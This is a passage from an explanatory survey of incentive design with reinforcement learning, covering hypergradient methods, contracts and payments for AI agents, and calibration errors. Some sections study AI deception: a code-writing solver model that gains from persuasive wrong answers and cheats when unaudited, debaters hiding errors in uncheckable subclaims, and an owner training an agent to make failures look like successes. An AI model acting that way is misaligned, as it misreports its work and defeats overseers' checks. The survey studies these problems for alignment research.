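Raising the fee by one unit lowers a_new by 0.1. If the designer uses −0.1 in place of da*/dτ, it gets a tenth of the true indirect effect, with the correct sign. If the designer follows ten learning steps under the same fee, the derivative becomes −(1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about −0.65, and with more steps it approaches −1. The designer never has to wait for agents to reach a best response, but with only a few steps it underestimates how far they will eventually adjust.

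This error is harmless for the welfare-maximising designer, whose hypergradient has only an indirect term. It can be serious when the hypergradient also has a direct term. The revenue-maximising operator would balance a direct gain of a against an apparent loss of only 0.1τ. It would settle on a fee of about 9.1 and earn 8.3, when a fee of 5 would have earned 25.

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to neural networks. The agents act under the current incentive, update their policies, and act again. The designer scores this new behaviour and differentiates the score back through the updates. It doesn't score the earlier behaviour because the agents had not yet reacted to the incentive. The agents also use the new data for their next update, which saves simulation time.

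*Learning to Incentivize Others* (2020) used a decentralised version of this method, in which agents learn to reward one another. Yang and colleagues point out that this requires some agents to have that learning mechanism, and they have a single designer set the incentives instead. Their method still assumes that agents learn by a gradient-based rule the designer can replicate, and that rewards are differentiable in the incentive. Artificial agents in a simulator can meet both conditions, but a designer of incentives for people has no such update rule to differentiate.

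Yang and colleagues criticise the AI Economist for treating the agents' learning as a black box, which they say forced it to rely on hard-to-tune methods such as introducing taxes gradually. They tested their alternative in Gather-Trade-Build and two smaller games. In one of these, Escape Room, an agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but only if a given number of others pull a lever, which reduces each one's reward by 1. The designer can add up to 2 to any agent's reward, and anything above 1 is enough to make pulling the lever worthwhile. With five agents and two needed at the lever, the best achievable total is just under 26, which is 30 for the three who leave, minus the 2 lost by pulling the lever and the slightly more than 2 given as incentives.

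Yang and colleagues report near-optimal cooperation in the smaller games, well above what designers that ignored the agents' learning achieved. In Gather-Trade-Build, they report a better balance of equality and productivity than earlier tax methods produced. They ran each method eight times in Escape Room but four times in Gather-Trade-Build, so the tax result has less support. There is also no proof that the method's short-sighted derivative leads to the best incentive.

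### Estimating the hypergradient from observed behaviour

Thoma and colleagues do offer a convergence theorem, and their method does not depend on how the agent learns. They assume entropy regularisation, under which the agent's best policy has a known form: the probability of each action is proportional to e^(Q/λ), where Q is the long-run reward from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. The derivative of this policy is

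dπ/dx = (1/λ) · π · ∂A/∂x.

The advantage, A, measures how much better an action is than the agent's average action in the same state. If the designer raises an action's advantage, the agent takes that action more often, especially when λ is small. The formula replaces the matrix inverse. For an incentive that only adds payments, the designer can estimate ∂A/∂x from observed behaviour and its own payment rule, without knowing the agent's original reward.

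Thoma and colleagues' algorithm, Hyper Policy Gradient Descent (HPGD), samples an agent or situation, observes some behaviour, estimates the hypergradient and uses it to adjust the incentive slightly. Agents may have different preferences, and outside conditions such as the weather may vary, but each agent solves its own problem, unaffected by what the others do. HPGD therefore does not cover drivers who slow each other down or the traders in Gather-Trade-Build. Thoma and colleagues leave games among the agents for future work.

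The theorem assumes bounded rewards, a smooth designer objective and access to behaviour within a distance δ of the unique regularised best response. After T steps of size α, the expected squared size of the hypergradient is at most of the order of

1/(αT) + δ + α.

The first term shrinks with more steps. The last comes from noise in the samples and shrinks with a smaller step size. The middle term doesn't shrink with longer training by the designer, so an error remains if the agents always stop learning early. If α and δ both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, the whole bound does too. The bound guarantees only convergence to a stationary point, where the hypergradient is zero. This point could be the best incentive, a poor local optimum or a plateau like the fee of 12.

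#### Two tests of HPGD

Thoma and colleagues first tested HPGD in a grid of four rooms, where an agent walks to one of two goals. The designer places penalties on cells to steer the agent through a marked cell, but larger penalties lower the designer's score. The agent's route to one goal comes close to the marked cell even without penalties, but for the other goal the designer has to block the shortest route completely, so placing no penalties is a local optimum. They compared HPGD with Adaptive Model Design, which computes the exact hypergradient with full access to the agent's problem, and a zeroth-order method, which estimates slopes from the designer's scores alone.

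With λ = 0.001 and the lowest cost on penalties, HPGD scored 0.91, against 0.58 for Adaptive Model Design and 0.59 for the zeroth-order method. The noise in its estimates appears to have helped it escape the local optimum. Thoma and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this setting to demonstrate the effect. HPGD was clearly ahead in only two of nine settings, and Adaptive Model Design scored higher than HPGD in five. The results therefore support HPGD as a method that needs less information, but not that it generally finds better incentives.

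In a second test, the designer set an income tax and a separate sales tax on each of three goods, for two groups of households with different tastes. HPGD raised welfare by about 25%, faster than the zeroth-order method. It also taxed the most popular good lightly and the least popular one more heavily. The zeroth-order method eventually reached similar welfare without distinguishing among the goods, so welfare in this model probably depends little on the individual sales taxes.

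Thoma and colleagues also give a faster version for designers that control the agents' training, as designers in a simulator usually do. It stops most rounds of training early, at random, and reweights the results so that the average estimate stays the same. For a squared error of about 2^(−K) in the agents' policy, the number of training steps falls from the order of K·2^K to the order of K². For K = 10, ignoring constants, that is 100 steps instead of 10,240. However, the resulting hypergradient is noisier.

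#### When the designer sees only the outcome

Estimating ∂A/∂x is hard. The advantage A compares an action with the average action in the same state, so the designer needs to see what follows from several actions in that state. Thoma and colleagues assume an oracle that can restart the agent in any state. A simulator can do this, but a designer that only watches an agent operate may never see the same state twice.

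*Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues, 2026) avoids the restarts by rearranging the formula. The indirect effect is a covariance between an action's value to the designer and the derivative of its value to the agent. A covariance is the same whichever of the two quantities has its average subtracted. Thoma and colleagues subtract it from the agent's derivative, a long list of numbers with one for each adjustable part of the incentive. Kudo and colleagues subtract it from the designer's value, a single number that the designer has to learn anyway.

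In the payment example at p = 3, the agent works half the time. Work is worth 7 to the designer after payment, and idleness is worth 0. One more unit of payment raises the agent's value from working by 1 and doesn't change its value from idleness. Subtracting the average derivative from the agent's derivative gives 0.5 × 7 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.75. Subtracting the designer's average value from the designer's value instead gives 0.5 × (7 − 3.5) × 1 = 1.75. Dividing 1.75 by λ gives the indirect effect on the designer's profit.

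Because the two formulas are equal, the convergence theorem of Thoma and colleagues also applies to the new method. The method still assumes that the agent has reached its unique regularised best response, and that the designer can read the agent's learned policy and values. "Decentralised" here means that the designer cannot interfere with the agent's learning. The method would suit a warehouse operator whose robots come with fixed software, but a designer cannot read people's values directly. Kudo and colleagues suggest estimating them from behaviour, which would add another source of error.

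They repeated the four-room task on a 104-state grid with one goal and only 100 sampled trajectories per update. Their method beat a designer that ignored the agent's response, another hypergradient method and several versions of HPGD. At λ = 0.001, the versions of HPGD without the oracle placed no penalties. HPGD had avoided this outcome at the same λ in the earlier study, so its success there probably depended on having more informative samples. The new method also reached the best result in the fewest steps in a building with four temperature zones, where the designer adjusted eight insulation and airflow settings.

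The clearest evidence that the indirect effect matters comes from a three-state game. The designer gains whenever the agent visits a particular state, where the designer can either let the agent collect a reward of 2 or impose a loss of 1. The designer's goal is to grant the reward as rarely as possible without driving the agent away. The new method granted it about 53% of the time, and the agent visited at almost every opportunity. Designers that ignored the indirect effect did not account for the agent leaving when rewards were too rare. They granted the reward about 40% of the time, and the agent visited at only 47% of opportunities.

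### Penalties for a poor response

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, object that the standard theory of implicit derivatives needs an agent's objective with a single, well-behaved peak, which long-run reward in reinforcement learning generally lacks. They remove the inner problem instead. Their designer chooses both the incentive and the agent's behaviour, but pays a penalty for behaviour that falls short of a best response:

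maximise W(x, a) − κ · [max U − U(a, x)].

The bracket is what the agent could gain by switching to its best response, and κ is the weight of the penalty. The operator that wants revenue should charge 5. With κ = 10, this method gives a fee of 5.26 and a predicted usage of 5.26 units, but the agent would really use 4.74. With κ = 100, the fee is 5.03. The designer is always slightly optimistic, because it can assume that the agent deviates a little from its best response in the designer's favour, as long as the penalty is smaller than the designer's gain.

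Shen and colleagues prove that a gap of at most δ requires κ to grow in proportion to 1/δ. A larger κ requires smaller steps, and the number of iterations grows roughly in proportion to κ. Before each step, the designer must also approximately solve the agent's problem to estimate the gap. The convergence theorem assumes smooth objectives, entropy-like regularisation and an environment in which every policy can eventually reach every state. Like HPGD, the method is guaranteed only to approach a stationary point.

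Ties are still a problem with the penalty. To differentiate max U with respect to the incentive, Shen and colleagues need all of the agent's best responses to give the same derivative. In the payment example at p = 3, working gives a derivative of 1 and idling gives 0, so the condition fails at the payment the designer is looking for. Regularisation fixes this by making the best response unique.

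Shen and colleagues also treat two agents in a zero-sum game, where one's gain is the other's loss. The penalty is then the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its policy alone, which is zero only in equilibrium. They tested this in five random environments with 10 states and 5 actions per agent. The designer could add up to 0.2 to one agent's reward at each step, at the other's expense. Their method gave the designer a higher reward than the meta-gradient method of Yang and colleagues and a version without adjustable incentives. In a separate test on ten random games with 100 states, it also beat a designer and an agent that each followed their own gradient. These are small artificial problems, and most economic settings, including taxation and trade, are not zero-sum.

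### Moving both levels at once

This retraining would be unnecessary if the designer and the agents could each take one step at a time and still reach the right answer. Liu and colleagues claim in the subtitle of *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (2022) that "simultaneous design-and-play ensures global convergence".

The resource fee example shows why this can work. Suppose in each round the agent moves halfway to its best response, while the designer changes the fee by a quarter of the hypergradient, which is a − 6 at the current use a. Starting from a use of 10 and no fee, the fee rises to 1 in the first round, before the agent has reacted. After five rounds, the fee is 4.05 and use has fallen to 7.2. The fee then overshoots slightly before it settles at its best value of 4 and use settles at 6.

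The designer in this example succeeds because it is given da*/dτ = −1 from the start. In a complex simulator, it would have to estimate this derivative while the agents were still learning. Thoma and colleagues list methods for doing this in reinforcement learning as an open problem, even with a single agent.

### Several agents can have several equilibria

Entropy regularisation gives a single agent a unique best response, but a group of agents can still have several equilibria. Suppose two firms choose between standards A and B, and each gains 10 if they match. Even with λ = 1, there are three equilibria: both firms nearly always choose A, both nearly always choose B, or both choose each standard with equal probability. A small subsidy for A shifts each equilibrium slightly, and the hypergradient measures the shift only in the one the simulated firms have reached. It does not show whether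 a larger subsidy would move the firms from B to A.

The convergence theorems for HPGD and the penalty method do not cover such cases, because they apply only to agents that do not affect one another or to two agents in a regularised zero-sum game. In Shen and colleagues' general formulation, the designer chooses the equilibrium that suits it best, although a cautious designer might plan for the worst one. A platform that subsidised A expecting the best equilibrium could pay for the subsidy and still find both firms using B.

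## Contracts and payments for AI agents

The methods so far assume that the designer can retrain, restart or inspect the agents it pays. A company that hires AI agents from other companies cannot do any of these things. It can see what an agent delivers and pay for that, but the agent's owner has its own interests. Economists call this the principal–agent problem, and researchers have begun to combine economic theory about it with two-level learning.

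### Paying for results when effort is hidden

A contract is a promise of payments that depend on observed outcomes. The designer ties payment to outcomes because it cannot see what the agent did, a condition economists call hidden action. A company that orders a market forecast from an AI agent can see whether the forecast came true, but not whether the agent checked its sources. Limited liability means that payments cannot be negative, so the designer can withhold pay but not impose a fine.

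This example comes from Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, with all payoffs multiplied by 90 to avoid fractions. The agent succeeds 90% of the time with careful work, which costs it 72, and 10% of the time with careless work, which costs it nothing. Success is worth 140 to the designer, and failure nothing.

| Contract | Agent's gain from careful work | Agent's gain from careless work | Designer's profit |
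|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | −72 | 0 | 14 |
| 80 for success | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 90 for success | 9 | 9 | 45 |
| 100 for success | 18 | 10 | 36 |
| 81 for success, fine of 9 for failure | 0 | 0 | 54 |

Careful work raises the chance of success by 80 percentage points, so the agent needs at least 72/0.8 = 90 per success to choose it. At exactly 90 the agent is indifferent, and the table is based on the assumption that it breaks the tie in the designer's favour. A payment of 80 is worse for the designer than no payment, because the agent still works carelessly and the designer pays whenever careless work happens to succeed.

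The best contract without fines leaves the agent a surplus of 9. In the last row, the designer recovers that surplus by fining failure, and earns as much as if it could observe the work and pay exactly 72 for it. Hidden action is therefore costly here only when combined with limited liability. The cost rises steeply when outcomes are weaker evidence of effort. If careful work succeeded 55% of the time and careless work 45%, the agent would need 720 per success to work carefully, and the designer would do better to accept careless work.

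### A contract in every state

Ivanov and colleagues extend this one-off bargain to a sequence of tasks. In each state, the designer offers a contract, the agent sees it and picks an action, and the outcome determines both the payment and the next state.

If the designer's payment rule is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Under contract b in state s, the long-run value of action a is

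Q(s, b, a) = (expected payment for a under b) + Q̄(s, a).

The second term covers the cost of the action and the value of the states that follow, assuming the designer follows its rule in those states. The current contract affects only the first term, the immediate payment. An agent that has learned Q̄ and knows how likely each outcome is can therefore respond to any contract, including one it has never seen.

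The designer treats the agent's responses as part of its own environment. For each action a* that it might want, it looks for the cheapest contract under which

(expected payment for a*) + Q̄(s, a*) ≥ (expected payment for a) + Q̄(s, a)

for every other action a, with no negative payments. These conditions are linear in the payments, so linear programming finds the cheapest contract. The designer then picks the action that leaves it the highest long-run profit. In the example, it compares 45 for careful work with 14 for careless work.

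The algorithm alternates between the two problems. It starts with a designer that pays nothing, finds the agent's best response, finds the designer's best payment rule against that agent, and repeats. Ivanov and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches an equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds, where T is the last time step. Nothing follows the last step, so the first round finds the right contracts there. In the second round, the agent correctly values arriving in each state at the last step, so the contracts one step earlier are also right. Each further round corrects the contracts one step earlier, until it reaches the first step.

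The algorithm can cycle forever when the interaction has no last step. Ivanov and colleagues show this with a two-state example in which the designer earns 1.5 whenever the system moves from one state to the other. The designer first offers 1.25 for leaving state 1 and nothing in state 2. The agent then expects future payments in state 1, where it sometimes gets paid by luck even when idle, so it is reluctant to leave. It would now need about 1.65 to do so, which is more than the move is worth, so the designer withdraws the offer. Once the agent stops expecting payments in state 1, 1.25 looks sufficient again and the cycle restarts. This matters in practice because many commercial relationships have no agreed last round.

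For larger problems, Ivanov and colleagues estimate both sides' values with neural networks. They tested this on simulated ten-stage projects with 1,023 states, where the designer could not see the agent's effort. Against an agent that responded perfectly, the learned contracts earned within 1–2% of the best possible profit, although the designer aimed for the right action in only about 90% of states. The mistakes were probably in states that the projects rarely reached.

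This accuracy is encouraging because the best contracts leave the agent exactly indifferent between the intended action and an alternative, so small errors are expensive. In the example, a designer that pays 89 instead of 90 no longer gets careful work, and its profit falls from 45 to about 5. Ivanov and colleagues propose "nudging", a small extra payment that makes the agent strictly prefer the intended action. The payment has to cover twice the largest possible error in the designer's estimate of the agent's values, and it costs more when outcomes reveal less about actions.

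### Threats the designer would not carry out

The algorithm searches for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the designer's contracts are its best choice from every state onwards. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the designer commits at the start to a whole plan, which may include contracts that it would later prefer to change. Being able to commit to such contracts can raise its profit.

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the difference by running the task from the table twice. Success in the first stage leads to state A and failure leads to state B, but the second task is the same in either state. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the designer pays 90 per success in both stages. The designer earns 90 in total, and the agent gains 18.

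A designer that could commit might threaten to pay nothing in state B. An agent that failed in the first stage would then also lose its second-stage surplus of 9, so a first-stage payment of 81 would be enough to secure careful work. The designer's profit would rise to 95 and the agent's gain would fall to 9. Ivanov and colleagues put the increase in profit at 4%, but they leave out the times the unpaid agent succeeds by luck in state B. Including these brings the increase to nearly 6%.

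The threat lowers the two sides' combined gain from 108 to 104. It also punishes bad luck, since even a careful agent lands in state B 10% of the time. In state B, the designer would earn 31 more by abandoning the threat and paying for careful work, so the agent has good reason not to believe it. Ivanov and colleagues prefer the subgame-perfect solution because it doesn't require the agent to believe such a threat, and because learning agents make mistakes that would trigger the punishment and hurt both sides.

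Their preference suits a designer that can revise its contracts at any time. A platform could make the threat credible by publishing its payment rule in software it could not alter, and the algorithm would then find a solution that earns the platform less than it could get. When the designer can observe the agent's actions, the two solutions are the same, because the designer pays exactly what the work costs the agent, leaving the agent no surplus to lose.

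### Paying two agents to cooperate

The theory extends to several agents only if they always settle on the equilibrium the designer prefers, and Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that independent learners have no reason to do so. They use the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain their solution. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 4.

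Paying each agent 1 when both cooperate makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. The designer can also promise 2 to any agent that cooperates alone. Cooperation is then at least as good as defection whatever the other agent does, and if both cooperate, the designer doesn't have to pay the 2. The payoffs still tie, so a cautious designer would offer slightly more.

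Ivanov and colleagues tested this approach in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps. An agent earns a reward of 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Selfish agents take both kinds, even though leaving each other's coins alone would raise their total reward. The designer recommends an action to each agent and pays for compliance. Its main objective is to maximise the agents' total reward, and its secondary objective is to keep payments low.

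In training, the designer matched the total reward of fully cooperative agents while paying out slightly more than 30% of that total. Ivanov and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch under the learned payment rule, without giving the designer access to them. The total reward and the payments stayed close to their training values, and the agents followed the recommendations in about 80–90% of states. A simpler scheme with the same budget, which topped up the agents' rewards by a constant proportion, produced much lower welfare, so the timing of payments mattered as well as the amount.

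This is a harder test than the one Zheng and colleagues used for their taxes, because the agents were new. However, the designer in the Coin Game observed every action, so the result doesn't involve hidden action. The designer also used the simulated agents' value estimates during training. A designer that hires other companies' agents would have to build its own imitations of them, and the experiment doesn't test what happens when those imitations are poor.

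### How many agents to hire, and at what price

A designer that hires agents decides how many to hire as well as how much to pay them. Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026) search over both at once in *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The two choices interact because each new agent changes the game for those already in it.

Molina Concha and colleagues test their method on Clean-up, a game in which harvesters collect apples that grow only if someone keeps a river clean. Five harvesters are always present. The designer can recruit up to five cleaners, and a tax on the harvesters pays for them. No harvester may end up worse off than without the scheme, and each cleaner must earn at least zero. The method retrains the agents for each candidate contract and chooses candidates by Bayesian optimisation. Mguni and colleagues did the same with tolls, but here the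 optimisation also takes into account the chance that everyone would accept the contract. Each search tried only 20 contracts.

The best contract recruited all five cleaners with a tax of 4%. The harvesters' return rose from 30.27 to 49.96, and the cleaners' return was 0.28. This contract depends heavily on the assumption that cleaners will work for nearly nothing. If their owners could earn 5 elsewhere, the tax would have to be higher, and five cleaners might no longer be worth hiring. The reported baseline is also weak because it has no cleaners. A comparison with simpler ways of choosing among the same contracts would be a better test of the search method.

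The designer could learn how much an agent needs to be paid by making offers. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) analyses a two-phase mechanism that does this for one designer and a single agent. In the first phase, the designer searches for the smallest payment that makes the agent choose each action in each state. If the agent needs 3 and the designer knows only that the figure is below 10, the designer can offer 5 (accepted), then 2.5 (refused), then 3.75 (accepted), halving the uncertainty each time. The designer repeats each offer over many episodes because the agent is still learning. In the second phase, the designer uses these payments as the prices of actions and learns which actions are worth paying for.

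Helou states a theorem under which the average welfare lost per episode shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows. The theorem requires that the designer observes the agent's actions and that the agent visits every state often. It also requires that the agent's total losses from poor choices grow more slowly than the number of episodes. This last condition is restrictive because it rules out an agent that keeps refusing 3.75 in the hope of a better offer, and a company might well train its AI agent to bargain this way.

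In the paper's simulation, an agent can reach its goal quickly by polluting or take a costly detour that reduces pollution. The simulation compares no payment with a fixed subsidy for the detour, and does not test the two-phase mechanism. The subsidy raised welfare and lowered pollution, as expected, since Helou set it to offset the agent's cost.

### Rewarding a solver and its auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies two-level learning to a pair of language models, a solver that produces answers and an auditor that checks them. The models have separate objectives, but one developer trains and owns both.

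The model comes from the economics of law enforcement. The solver gains Ω from a persuasive wrong answer and loses D if it is caught. It prefers honesty only if the probability of an audit times D is at least Ω. The auditor earns a reward for catching a wrong answer, but incurs one penalty for every audit and another for every false alarm.

Suppose Ω is 1, the penalty D is 4, the reward for a catch is 3, and each of the auditor's costs is 1. The solver is then indifferent when the auditor checks 25% of answers, and the auditor is indifferent when 50% of answers are honest. These two rates form the only equilibrium. Doubling D halves the audit rate to 12.5% but leaves honesty at 50%, because the level of dishonesty that makes checking worthwhile depends on the auditor's own payoffs, which D doesn't change. Raising the reward for a catch from 3 to 7 increases honesty to 75%.

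Learning agents may not settle at this equilibrium. The designer's ideal, in which every answer is honest and there are no audits, isn't an equilibrium because a solver that nobody checks has a reason to cheat. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the rewards should keep changing during training.

In the experiment, the solver was a model with 7 billion parameters that either wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. The designer valued a correct program that raised no alarm at 1, a caught bug at 0.5, an abstention at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and an undetected bug at −1. Training used a different set of rewards, which an outer search chose from eight preset profiles. In each of 80 rounds, the search trained both models under one profile, measured the designer's value on separate problems, and used the score to choose the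 next profile.

Incorrect programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of the solver's responses. They stayed at about 60% with two fixed sets of rewards and with the solver trained alone. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, so part of the difference could be luck. The main comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of changing rewards during training from the benefit of finding a better profile. Separating the two would require training under each of the eight profiles from start to finish.

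The results on 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a different set of programming tasks, were mixed. The solver produced incorrect programs on 56.75% of them, compared with 84% for a solver trained with one of the fixed rewards. But it abstained so often that it solved fewer problems than the fixed-reward solver, and on the designer's own measure it scored below the model it had started from. The search had found rewards that balanced attempting and abstaining on the training problems, but that balance was wrong for the new ones.

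### Rewards that agents fail to learn from

Agarwal and colleagues judge rewards by the behaviour those rewards produce in training. A designer could instead choose rewards by proving that they favour honesty in equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) takes this approach to debates between AI systems, where a dishonest debater can hide its error in a subclaim that nobody can feasibly check.

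In this protocol, a prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks the subclaim where it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and the process repeats on that subclaim until it reaches a claim simple enough for a reliable judge to decide. The estimator is rewarded for accurate probabilities, and the prover for exposing the estimator's errors. If the estimator plays a best response and some further conditions hold, an honest prover can expect a positive reward and a dishonest one a negative reward.

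Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play both roles on questions about long passages. They report that the agents converged to degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or settling into uninformative play. Their measurements support the weaker conclusion that the agents barely learned. The prover's policy hardly changed, and its average reward was mostly negative or close to zero. For the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate, the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

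Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the theory, but they call the failures structural and not a matter of scale. The second claim is hard to accept because the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and little computing power. The judge was another language model, and its noisy verdicts further weakened the training signal. According to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the theory, debate may stop being useful if arguments hinge on tiny changes in estimated probabilities, but it should remain safe in that debaters should still gain nothing from dishonesty.

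The experiment shows a practical weakness in rewards derived from equilibrium theory. The guarantee applies only to an estimator that has found its best response, and these estimators had not. A search like that of Agarwal and colleagues does not need this assumption because it scores what the agents actually do, but its result depends on the particular models and training method.

### Whether a deployed agent responds to payment

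In these experiments, agents receive payments as training rewards. Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when training makes that behaviour more likely. A deployed model usually has fixed weights, so a payment cannot change it in this way. None of these studies tests whether offering such a model payment changes its behaviour.

An agent with fixed weights can still respond to a change in its incentive if it observes the current incentive and has trained under many different ones, as the agents in *The AI Economist* did. An agent that trained under a single contract may not have learned to consider the terms. If it trained at 90 per success, it might keep working carefully after the designer cut the payment to 50, and its owner would lose an average of 27 per task. A designer that tested only the agent would wrongly conclude that 50 was enough.

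With a language model, the owner can put the contract in the prompt and instruct the model to maximise earnings. Simulated populations of language-model workers depend on such prompts. How the model responds to the contract then depends on the instruction and on whether the model can work out that 89 per success is too little and 90 is just enough. Without the instruction, a model trained to be helpful might work just as carefully without payment.

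The agent's owner receives the money and can also respond to the contract. An owner that loses 27 per task will eventually retrain the agent, change its prompt or withdraw it. The owner might even train the agent to make failures look like successes, since payment depends on observed outcomes. A designer therefore needs to predict the joint best response of the agent and its owner, and the owner's part may take months to appear.

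A direct test would offer one deployed agent the same task at payments above and below the predicted threshold, with and without an instruction to maximise its owner's earnings. The tester would then repeat the offers after the owner had seen the accounts and had time to change the agent.

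## What calibration errors do to an incentive

A designer that searches in a simulator chooses an incentive based on predictions about agents who have never faced that incentive. Calibration leaves some error in those predictions, and the damage an error does has little to do with its size. In the resource-fee example, overestimating the harm by 25% loses less than 3% of welfare, but in an equally simple payment problem, underestimating a worker's cost by 5% loses the whole benefit.

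### Five kinds of error

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy's simulation-to-reality gap as its score in the simulator minus its score on the same measure in reality. It traces the gap to differences in what the policy observes, how its actions take effect, how one state leads to the next and what earns a reward. Incentive design needs a slightly different list, because the designer also has to model the agents. A simulator can have a wrong parameter, lack a mechanism, give the designer observations that are unavailable in reality, score the wrong objective, or contain agents that behave differently from real ones.

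The table adds one error of each kind to the resource fee. As before, agents draw water from an aquifer, an agent that uses a units gets a benefit of 10a − a²/2, each unit harms others by 4, and the best fee is 4.

| Error in the simulator | Fee charged | Real use | Real welfare | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter: harm estimated at 5 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 | 18 |
| Structure: private wells left out | 4 | 7 | −3.5 | 17.5 |
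| Observation: meters miss a fifth of the water | 4 | 6.8 | 17.7 | 18 |
| Objective: damage to a wetland left out | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Behaviour: agents react to only half the fee | 4 | 8 | 16 | 18 |

In the second row, agents can drill private wells into the same aquifer and pump water for 3 a unit, so they all do this when the fee is 4. They draw 7 units each, the fee raises no revenue, and pumping adds a cost to the harm, so welfare is lower than with no fee. In the third row, an agent pays only 3.2 for each unit it actually draws. In the fourth, each unit also causes 2 of damage to a wetland, which nobody included in social welfare. In the last, agents get one bill a year and give it too little attention.

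The sizes of these losses depend on the numbers chosen. If pumping cost 5 a unit, for example, nobody would drill at a fee of 4, and leaving out the wells would cause no loss. But the omission is a structural error, and better estimates of the benefit or the harm would not reveal it. A designer could arrive at the right fee of 3 by accident if it entered a harm of 3, much as an inflated elasticity improved the Saez tax, but that harm estimate would be wrong for every other decision.

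Published simulators are vulnerable to all five errors. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their method assumes the designer can observe everything relevant to the best tax, whereas a real tax office does not see unreported income. Trott and colleagues built a simulated pandemic in which federal subsidies change what US states aim for, and they describe this effect as a modelling assumption.

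*From Individual Learning to Market Equilibrium* (2025) separates structural from parametric errors in a simulated labour market. It turns a standard economic model into a single-agent learning problem and compares the learned policy with the model's competitive equilibrium. The learned policy differed markedly from the equilibrium and extracted excess profits. Part of the difference was structural, because single-agent training treats market conditions as fixed when firms together shape them. The rest was parametric and came from mismatched assumptions about costs and discounting.

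Liu and colleagues measured a gap in observation for AI agents. GPT-5 made errors in 13.5% of its calls to software tools when the instructions were in English and 28.5% when they were in Chinese, often because it filled in values in the user's language where the tool expected English. Suppose a company pays an agent's owner for each valid call and sets the price based on tests in English. With Chinese-speaking customers, the owner would earn 17% less per attempt than the company had calculated, and might withdraw the agent.

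### Why the resource fee tolerates errors

Real welfare at a fee of τ is 18 − (τ − 4)²/2. The designer sets the fee equal to its estimate of the harm, so an error of 1 in that estimate lowers welfare by 0.5 and an error of 2 lowers it by 2. Small errors have little effect because welfare is nearly flat around its peak. An error of 4 lowers welfare by 8, to 10, the same level as with no fee.

An error in the benefit parameter b does not change the designer's choice of fee, because the best fee depends only on the harm. Suppose the designer believes that b is 12 when it is really 10. It still charges 4, the best possible fee, but its predictions are badly wrong. It expects each agent to use 8 units and welfare to reach 32, when actual use is 6 and actual welfare is 18.

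This tolerance disappears if the designer targets a fixed level of use, such as the 6 units the aquifer can replenish. The designer then sets the fee 6 below its estimate of b. If it estimates b at 12, it charges 6, agents use only 4 units, and welfare falls to 16. The simulator and its error are the same as before, so whether b has to be accurate depends on what the designer uses it for.

### When a small error costs everything

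Suppose a task is worth 10 to the designer, and an agent does it only if the pay covers its cost. In the simulator the cost is 4, so the designer offers 4 and expects a profit of 6. If the true cost is 4.2, the agent refuses and the designer earns nothing, when paying 4.2 would have earned 5.8. If the true cost is 3.8, the agent accepts and the designer overpays by only 0.2, even though the calibration error is the same size.

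Paying 5 would yield a profit of 5 for any cost up to 5. If the simulator is right, that is 1 less than paying 4 would yield, but it protects against an underestimate of the cost. A search in the simulator will never choose 5, because it compares payments only at the simulated cost, where paying 4 is more profitable. Good incentives are often exactly at the point where the agent's choice changes, as the cheapest contract for careful work was. A designer can plan for the highest plausible cost or learn the true cost by making offers, but both require more than maximising profit in one fitted simulator.

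A small calibration error does less harm when agents differ. Suppose the simulator has many workers, with costs spread evenly between 2 and 6. The best payment is 6, which everyone accepts. If every true cost is 0.2 higher, 5% of the workers refuse, and profit per worker is 3.80, almost exactly the best achievable. A platform that pays thousands of drivers has this protection, but a company that hires a thousand copies of one AI agent probably does not, because the copies may all have the same minimum acceptable payment.

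### A bound for fixed behaviour

Reinforcement learning has a standard result, the simulation lemma, for how far a policy's simulated value can be from its real one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose that simulated rewards are wrong by at most e. Suppose also that the simulated probabilities of the next state are wrong by at most d in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states. If the policy stays the same, its values in the simulator and in reality differ by at most

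e/(1−γ) + γd/(2(1−γ)²).

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1−γ) = 10 in total, so 1/(1−γ) acts as an effective horizon. A reward error can recur at every step, so the first term multiplies e by the horizon. A transition error has a larger effect because one wrong move can put the simulation in the wrong state and make every later reward wrong. Such moves can happen at any step, so the second term contains the horizon squared.

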